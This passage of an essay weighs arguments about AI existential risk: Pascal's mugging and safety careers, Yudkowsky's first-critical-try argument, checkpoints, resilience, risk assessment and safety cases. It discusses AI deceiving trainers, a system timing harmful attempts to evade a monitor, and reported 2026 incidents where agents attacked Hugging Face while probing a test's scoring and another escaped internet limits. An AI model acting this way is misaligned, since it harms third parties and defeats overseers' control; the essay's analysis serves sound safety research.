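Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defence of Fanaticism* describes further problems with rejecting fanaticism. Someone who rejects it may have to let her choices depend on remote events that she can't affect. For example, she might use the earlier utility function *n*/(*n* + 10 billion), where *n* is the number of people who ever live, to choose between creating 10 billion happy lives for certain and a 50 percent chance of creating 30 billion. If nobody else has ever lived, the certain option has the higher expected utility (0.5 against 0.375), but if 100 billion people have already lived, the gamble does (0.9188 against 0.9167). So she ought to find out how many people lived in ancient Egypt before she decides what to do about the future. In some cases, Wilkinson showed, she must also reject a ranking of two options that she knows she would accept whatever she learned about the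 past.

Fanaticism is still hard to accept, since a fanatic has to pay the mugger. But the results show that a calculation about existential risk isn't refuted just because it leads to fanaticism, since the alternatives also have consequences that most people would reject. The results don't help settle the dispute about special methods, because none of these arguments supports reserving a ceiling, a threshold or a leverage penalty for AI alone.

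### Is AI safety a mugging?

In 2012, supporters of the Singularity Institute often told Karnofsky that its goal was so important that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky called this a form of Pascal's mugging and declined to recommend the charity. He noted that the institute's leading figures rejected the argument too. Yudkowsky thought that people living shortly before an intelligence explosion should expect plenty of medium-sized chances to affect the future, and so don't need to rely on tiny ones. Karnofsky objected to the organisation and to this argument for funding it, but he considered existential risk a fairly promising cause and planned to investigate it.

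Wiblin compared work on existential risk with political campaigning. He put the chance that a volunteer will swing a US presidential election at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. He had never heard anyone reject campaigning merely because it combines a low probability with a high payoff, though people may object that the candidates are too similar or the chance too small. He guessed that a talented person who devoted her life to preventing a global catastrophe had a chance of success only one or two orders of magnitude lower, which is between 1 in a million and 1 in a billion. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, that range is worth 8 to 8,000 expected lives.

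The comparison shows that people accept small probabilities in everyday life, but the two estimates aren't equally well supported. Political scientists can study many elections, some of them very close, to work out how often a few votes matter, but nobody has a record of averted extinctions. A commenter on Wiblin's post added that a donor has to consider how many people claim to be saving the world because they are dishonest or overestimate themselves. The commenter suggested asking for achievements that a genuine expert would already have and a fraud would find hard to fake, such as good work in mathematics or computer science.

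Lewis (2023), in "Most* small probabilities aren't pascalian", preferred the comparison with ordinary safety work. On a typical flight, the risk of an engine failure is perhaps 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, and the risk of one that causes a fatal crash is below 1 in a million. Pilots train for it anyway, and nobody considers this a case of Pascal's mugging. Suppose that a year's training lowers the chance of a fatal crash by 1 in 10 million on each of the 500 flights a pilot makes, with 150 people on board. The training has only a 1 in 20,000 chance of preventing a fatal crash that year, but it saves 0.0075 expected lives. At $10 million per life, that is worth $75,000, so a few days in a simulator are good value.

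Lewis suggested that no risk of 1 in a million or more should count as Pascalian. This is a sensible rule for deciding when to listen to an argument, but it doesn't show whether a particular estimate for AI is right. Engineers, by contrast, have a great deal of evidence for their estimates about engines.

### The chance that one person makes a difference

People who defend AI safety work often say that it can't be a Pascal's mugging because the risk is high. Even the superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent by 2100 is nothing like one in a quadrillion. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, a LessWrong post of 25 April, explains why this reply fails. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.)

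When you decide whether to act against a possible disaster, the probability that matters is the probability that your action will prevent it. This can be minute even when the disaster is likely. Suppose God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or everyone to hell, and a stranger in an alley offers to fix the coin in exchange for your wallet. The 50 percent chance of hell is no reason to pay him, because he almost certainly can't affect the coin. The programmer Bram Cohen makes a sceptical version of this point. He favours work on AI safety, but doubts that groups which do nothing else contribute much to it.

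A commenter answered that most people who mention the high risk are thinking about governments. If the risk is high, a large government can probably do something about it, so the reply works well enough as an argument about policy. Thornley accepted this, but said he had mostly heard the reply used to reassure individuals considering a career change. For them, the missing step is too doubtful to leave out.

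Another commenter supplied part of it by pointing out that if many small actions add up to a substantial reduction in risk, it would be foolish to refuse them all because each is small. Suppose 10,000 people working on AI safety together lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. If they contribute equally, each lowers it by 1 in a million. With 8 billion people alive, each saves 8,000 lives in expectation. One in a million is a small probability, but no smaller than those in Lewis's examples, and the 8,000 lives don't include any future people.

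Dividing the reduction equally is a simplification. If the first 1,000 people achieve nine-tenths of it, the other 9,000 account for the remaining tenth of a percentage point, and each of them saves about 900 lives in expectation. The next person to join may add less still. If the total risk is only 0.38 percent, it can't be reduced by a whole percentage point. If the 10,000 people removed a tenth of it, each would save about 300 lives in expectation, which is still a lot for one career.

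The result changes completely if the whole group is very unlikely to achieve anything. If all 10,000 people together lower the risk by only one in a billion, each has a 1 in 10 trillion chance of making the difference, worth 0.0008 lives or about 16 days of life. Hardly anyone would choose a career for that reason alone, so a recruiter would have to appeal to the 10 quadrillion people who might live later, as Balfour's mugger does. Someone who suspects a mugging can therefore usefully ask whether the group as a whole has a reasonable chance of success. If it does, it is normal for each member to have only a small share of the credit, as voters and aircraft inspectors do.

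Thornley thinks the personal chance is high enough, because the situation is unsettled and most readers are at most about four introductions away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. The first reason is fair, but the second is weak because nearly everyone is a few introductions away from a president, including people trying to persuade him of the opposite.

People who work on AI safety can also raise the risk of catastrophe. In 2012 Karnofsky thought the Singularity Institute's approach would most likely have no effect, but would raise the risk if it had one. If a project has a 1 in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 0.9 in a million chance of causing one, its expected benefit falls from 8,000 lives to 800. If the two chances are reversed, the project has an expected loss of 800 lives, and a higher estimate of the danger from AI does not make the project any better.

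## Can AI risk be managed by trial, error and ordinary safety engineering?

The value of safety work depends partly on whether researchers can tell whether it has succeeded. Bostrom doubted that trial and error could work for existential risks of any kind, and Yudkowsky has developed a more detailed argument about AI.

### The first critical try

Yudkowsky set out the argument in 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster now published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute). He assumes that above some level of ability, an AI with the wrong goals could kill everyone. Developers can learn a great deal from weaker systems, but their alignment methods have to work the first time they run a system above that level, because nobody will be left to correct a mistake.

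The argument depends on two premises: people can't repair a failure above the dangerous level, and tests below that level differ too much from conditions above it. A more capable system has options that a weaker one lacks, so a weak system's training can't show how it will behave once it has those options. A system that is too weak to overpower its developers also has little reason to try, whatever its goals. Yudkowsky later compared this with lending someone ten dollars to find out whether you can trust him with a billion.

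Some faults may not appear in weaker systems. Yudkowsky worries, for example, that a system might behave well in order to deceive the people training it. He suggested that, if we know nothing else about when faults appear, we should guess that around half of them first appear after this kind of deception does.

Suppose a system has ten faults, and five appear only when it is already dangerous. Developers see the other five earlier and correct them. If they have an 80 percent chance of anticipating and preventing each late fault, their chance of preventing all five is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 33 percent. If only one fault appears late, their chance is 80 percent. The risk therefore depends heavily on how many faults appear late and how well people can prepare for them. Yudkowsky had no data on either, and his "half" was a guess.

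He wrote that he would accept a powerful and useful AI if it had less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. His position therefore differs from the demand for provable safety that Goertzel criticised in 2010. He also expected people to solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

Developers might avoid the test by never building anything that dangerous. Yudkowsky thought this would only delay it, because chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods. He expected five more groups to gain the ability to destroy the world within two years of the first group gaining it. Unless everyone stopped improving both hardware and software, somebody would eventually try to build such a system.

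In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, presented the case to a wider audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A review in Lawfare called its central thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The last question largely determines how much people can learn by trial and error.

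### Lessons from space probes

Yudkowsky defended the argument again in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, where ASI means artificial superintelligence. His main examples are spacecraft, which nobody can physically reach after launch. NASA's engineers designed the Viking 1 Mars lander to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. They never regained contact, because the error had disabled the system they relied on to correct errors. AI developers who plan to retrain a misbehaving system face a similar danger, since the system might prevent them.

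The Mars Observer failed in a different way. NASA lost contact with it after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to orbit Mars. The most likely explanation is that fuel vapours leaked past a valve, built up over months without gravity and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics and had experience with earlier probes, but no test on Earth had reproduced those conditions.

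These cases show that careful testing can miss a fatal fault. But Viking 1 was the first American craft to land on Mars, and it worked there for six years. Its engineers had learned enough from other spacecraft and from tests on Earth to succeed on their first attempt. Yudkowsky, who compares AI developers to medieval alchemists, would answer that these engineers understood their machine much better than AI developers understand theirs. That is a good reason to expect AI developers to do worse, but it doesn't show how much worse. A commenter on the essay made this point, arguing that the real disagreement is about how much of what people learn from weaker systems will carry over to dangerous ones, and that analogies can't measure this.

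### What weaker systems can teach

The best-known reply to the 2022 list came from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who agreed with much of it. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he accepted that alignment must work on the first critical try but denied that people can learn nothing from experiments and failures before then. He pointed out that researchers can already study small models of alignment failures. Yudkowsky objects in the later essay that he never said people could learn nothing.

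He also doubted that developers would face one enormous leap in ability. They train systems continuously as abilities grow, so before anyone has an AI that can design microscopic weapons, someone will have one that can do something slightly less impressive. He thought researchers could expose deception before it was too late by deliberately studying it in weaker systems. Solving deception would let them look for later faults without the system hiding them, and if they failed to solve it, those faults would hardly matter because humanity would be lost anyway.

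This weakens Yudkowsky's guess that half the faults will come as a surprise, but it doesn't address the faults he thought might appear only when a system has a real chance to seize power. A system could be honest about its present goals and still not know how it would act in that position, just as an honest person may not know how she would behave as a dictator.

A passage quoted in the comments on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* argues that methods that worked on GPT-3 do not have to work on GPT-5.4, because developers only have to get safely from one version to the next. It adds that the "sharp capabilities gain" Yudkowsky expected had not occurred by 2026.

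Suppose alignment has a 99 percent chance of surviving each of fifty upgrades. If developers could never repair a failure, their chance of getting through all fifty would be about 61 percent. If they can repair any failure in the first forty-five, only the last five matter, and their chance rises to 95 percent. But if each of those last five has only a 90 percent chance of going well, it falls to 59 percent. Small steps help by allowing repairs and by making each system more like the one before, but there is still a step after which repair is impossible. A comment on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* likewise argues that people must still generalise from failures they can observe to failures that kill the observer, however gradual the transition.

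A commenter on the 2026 reassessment also doubted that developers' tests were keeping up with their models. The commenter thought that Anthropic's checks for hidden misalignment rely heavily on its models being unable to conceal it, and so become less informative as the models improve. If so, developers could get less warning as the risk increases.

Christiano thought that having to get alignment right on the first try made the problem much harder for institutions but only somewhat harder for scientists. A company whose bridge collapses has to find out why, but AI companies can probably make valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it before it is too late. He therefore expected people to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning, and wanted them to have a plan that looked workable on paper before the problem became severe. His view is close to the weak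 claim about safety practice, that ordinary engineering still applies but may lack its usual feedback.

### Would people stop in time?

Other critics say that humanity will have several chances to stop a dangerous AI. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the checkpoints argument. In the psychologist Steven Pinker's short version, the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then at Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice if an AI was trying to exterminate them, and then turn it off. He has since expressed more concern, mainly about misuse. Others have pointed out that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy and chips until the whole economy ran without human labor.

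Swoboda and colleagues restate the argument in three steps. First, a threatening superintelligence can arise only if humanity passes several checkpoints, including deciding to build it, giving up control of the resources it needs, automating the economy, giving it access to dangerous weapons and failing to shut it down. Second, people can intervene at each checkpoint. Third, they can therefore prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions.

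They find the later checkpoints unconvincing. A superintelligence could earn money, manipulate people, break into weapons systems and copy itself before anyone tried to turn it off. They are more hopeful about the decision whether to build one, but this requires people to recognise the danger and cooperate. Developers struggle to predict what new systems will be able to do, and competition encourages them to play down risks. No leading laboratory joined the six-month pause proposed in an open letter in 2023.

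Their objection to the later checkpoints is partly true by definition, because they define a superintelligence as far better than people at nearly everything. A system could be dangerous long before that, when people might still be able to stop it. But several checkpoints give less protection if they can all fail for the same reason. If each of five checkpoints has an independent 50 percent chance of stopping the danger, the chance that at least one succeeds is 97 percent. If there is also a 20 percent chance that nobody recognises the danger, in which case every checkpoint fails, the overall chance falls to 78 percent.

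### Making failures survivable

Kapoor and Narayanan want society to rely mainly on resilience, meaning its ability to withstand harm and recover from it. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) explains how this would work. The paper is about people misusing AI, not AI with its own harmful goals. Kapoor and Narayanan call government action extraordinary when it restricts activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, puts the burden on companies that did not directly cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They don't rule out such action, but the more of these features it has, the stronger the justification they want.

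Kapoor and Narayanan's best example is computer security. For years, people have had free programs that find software flaws on a scale no human could match. Attackers could use them too, but defenders had better access to their own systems and used the programs to find flaws and fix them. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful and that teenagers could once bring down major websites. They want governments to pay for similar testing in hospitals, schools and power grids. To make biological attacks harder, they recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials.

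They think attempts to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands will fail suddenly if someone finds a cheaper way to train it. But they concede that governments have invested too little in resilience, partly because it requires many agencies to cooperate. Resilience is therefore a reasonable policy that governments may not carry out.

Stronger defences can also help against AI systems that act on their own. A system acting to harm people would probably have to use some of the same weaknesses as a human attacker, so with stronger defences in place it would need to be more capable before it became lethal. Developers would then have more survivable failures to learn from. The defences would not help indefinitely, since a sufficiently capable system might find weaknesses that nobody had thought to defend.

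### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

The first-critical-try argument works best for what Kasirzadeh calls a decisive catastrophe. In her account, one superintelligent system gains influence over every important part of society. The more computing power it controls, the better it becomes at acquiring more, and no opposing force is strong enough to stop it. If smaller harms gradually weaken institutions instead, she calls the result an accumulative catastrophe.

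Her example is set in 2040. Manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and mass unemployment have already left people distrustful and governments weak. Then an attack cuts power across three continents. Markets collapse, countries are too divided to respond together, and regional conflicts grow into wars. A society with more trust and stronger governments might have recovered from the same attack.

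This kind of disaster leaves more room for ordinary correction, because no single system has to be right the first time, and people survive the early failures and can respond to them. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, but expects society to become less able to correct itself as the damage builds up.

Suppose AI adds 6 points of damage to society each year, and people repair a fifth of the existing damage. The total levels off at 30, where a year's repairs equal a year's new damage. If AI adds 10 points a year, the total levels off at 50. But if damage above 40 weakens the institutions that do the repairs, so that they can repair only a twentieth of it each year, the total rises towards 200. Early repairs therefore help much more than late ones, and years of apparent stability are poor evidence that society could absorb a larger shock.

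Gradual harm can also be harder to learn from. Engineers know that something went wrong, and roughly when, if a rocket explodes, but people may disagree about whether AI contributed to a ten-year decline in trust in elections. Kasirzadeh therefore recommends overseers in each sector who share data, much as financial regulators watch for risks building up across many banks. For decisive risks, she recommends central control modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, including international monitoring and strict rules for development. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that such control could last, because AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium. If they are right, people can use ordinary methods against gradual harm but may lack a workable special method against a sudden catastrophe.

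### Failure rates and safety cases

Engineers in nuclear power and aviation already work on disasters that are too harmful to learn about by trial and error. In probabilistic risk assessment, they divide a possible accident into smaller failures, estimate the probability of each and combine the results. Suppose a nuclear plant loses outside power once in ten years, and each of its two backup generators fails to start 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, the plant loses all power once in 100,000 years. But if one in ten generator failures has a cause, such as a flood, that also disables the other generator, the plant loses all power about once in 10,000 years.

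Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues proposed a version for AI in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). Assessors first go through a list of the system's features, including its abilities, its knowledge and what it can access, and ask what harm each could lead to. They then trace the possible chains of events, working forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. Next they place the likelihood and severity of each outcome in broad bands, and record their evidence and assumptions. A software tool combines the results in a report card.

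The method is good for finding gaps in a safety plan, but the failure rates it needs are often missing. Nuclear engineers have records of how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has a similar record of how often a highly capable AI tries to escape control. Assessors instead use expert judgement, tests in which people attack the safeguards, and experiments on models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. Broad ranges reflect how uncertain the resulting estimates are, but the uncertainty multiplies when the estimates are combined. If an accident takes four steps, and the top of each range is ten times the bottom, the highest estimate for the accident is 10,000 times the lowest.

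AI may also violate the assumption that failures are independent. Suppose a system attempts something harmful in 1 task in 1,000, a monitor misses 1 attempt in 100, and the limits on the system's access fail 1 time in 100. If these failures are independent, the chance of harm is 1 in 10 million per task, or one harmful event every ten days on average at a million tasks a day. But if the system attempts harm just as often and only when it recognises that the monitor will miss it, the monitor provides no protection and harm occurs about ten times a day. Engineers' usual figures leave out this possibility because parts such as valves don't time their failures to avoid detection.

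A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It can include a probabilistic assessment but doesn't have to. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments that AI developers could use: that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, that it would behave well even if it could cause one, or, eventually, that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe.

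The first argument is the easiest to test, but it stops holding as systems improve. The second requires developers to show that the safeguards work against a system that tries to get around them. The third depends most directly on the assumption that good behaviour in tests will continue when the system has real power. Safety cases therefore still face Yudkowsky's objection, but they make developers state where they rely on that assumption, so outsiders can challenge it. A safety case can also become a formality if the developer writes it, chooses the tests and decides whether the result is good enough.

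The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, combines several of these ideas. Companies can follow it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those with the most capable models agree to assess serious risks, including loss of control, to decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and to report their reasoning to the EU's AI Office before they release a model. They also agree to report serious incidents. The code lets them describe risks in words as well as numbers, and sets no general limit like the British one for nuclear waste sites. This is understandable when the failure rates are unknown, but it leaves companies a lot of freedom to decide which risks are acceptable. Incident reports could eventually supply some of those rates, as they have in aviation.

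### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. According to OpenAI's incident report, published in August, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its agents had probably carried it out. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported that hundreds of agents had taken part. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

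This was a serious failure that people survived and could study, as Christiano had expected. But it is evidence against Schmidt's confidence that people would notice in time. People noticed the attack only after it was over, and the victim disclosed it before the developer knew that its own system was responsible.

OpenAI paused some of its training and resumed it in August. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past limits on its internet access, and OpenAI stopped the run. The Press Trust of India reported that the company then said it would pause other work in which its most capable models used tools. On 28 September OpenAI proposed safety cases for training.

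The September incident involved one agent and appears to have been much less serious. OpenAI may have become better at detecting such behaviour or limiting the damage. But both times, agents went beyond limits OpenAI had set, first in an evaluation and then in training. Any corrections OpenAI made after July did not prevent this from happening in another setting.

A short period without incidents is weak evidence that a repair has worked. If incidents like these happened at random about once every two months, a company that had fixed nothing would still have a 70 percent chance of getting through three weeks without one. It would need about six months without one to be 95 percent confident that incidents had become rarer. By then it would probably be training a different model, and the old record might not be a good guide to the new one. AI developers replace their systems too soon to measure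 how often they fail, whereas a nuclear plant can run the same kind of pump for decades.

The pauses also qualify what Swoboda and colleagues inferred from the laboratories' refusal to pause in 2023. In 2026, a leading developer stopped some training without waiting for all its rivals to agree. But it stopped after its agents had caused trouble, so its decision doesn't show that it would stop for a danger nobody had yet seen.

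Neither incident is direct evidence of whether alignment would hold in a system that could overpower humanity, since Yudkowsky and Christiano would both expect weaker systems to fail in ways that people survive. The incidents are better evidence about the institutions, which Christiano thought were the harder part of the problem. They show that a developer can respond to a failure but does not yet reliably prevent the next one.

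Both incidents happened while OpenAI was testing or training its systems, so a review just before release would have come too late. A safety case for training would address this problem, but a developer has to write it before the finished system exists. The evidence for it must therefore come from earlier models, and the developer has to assume that what people learned from them will carry over to the new one.

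Developers could test that assumption by recording, before each training run, which kinds of misbehaviour they expect and how often they expect their safeguards to fail. Outsiders could then compare these predictions with the results. Accurate predictions over many runs would support Christiano's view that developers can learn a lot from weaker systems. If each new model misbehaved in ways nobody had predicted, developers would have good reason to stop before building one whose mistakes they could not repair.
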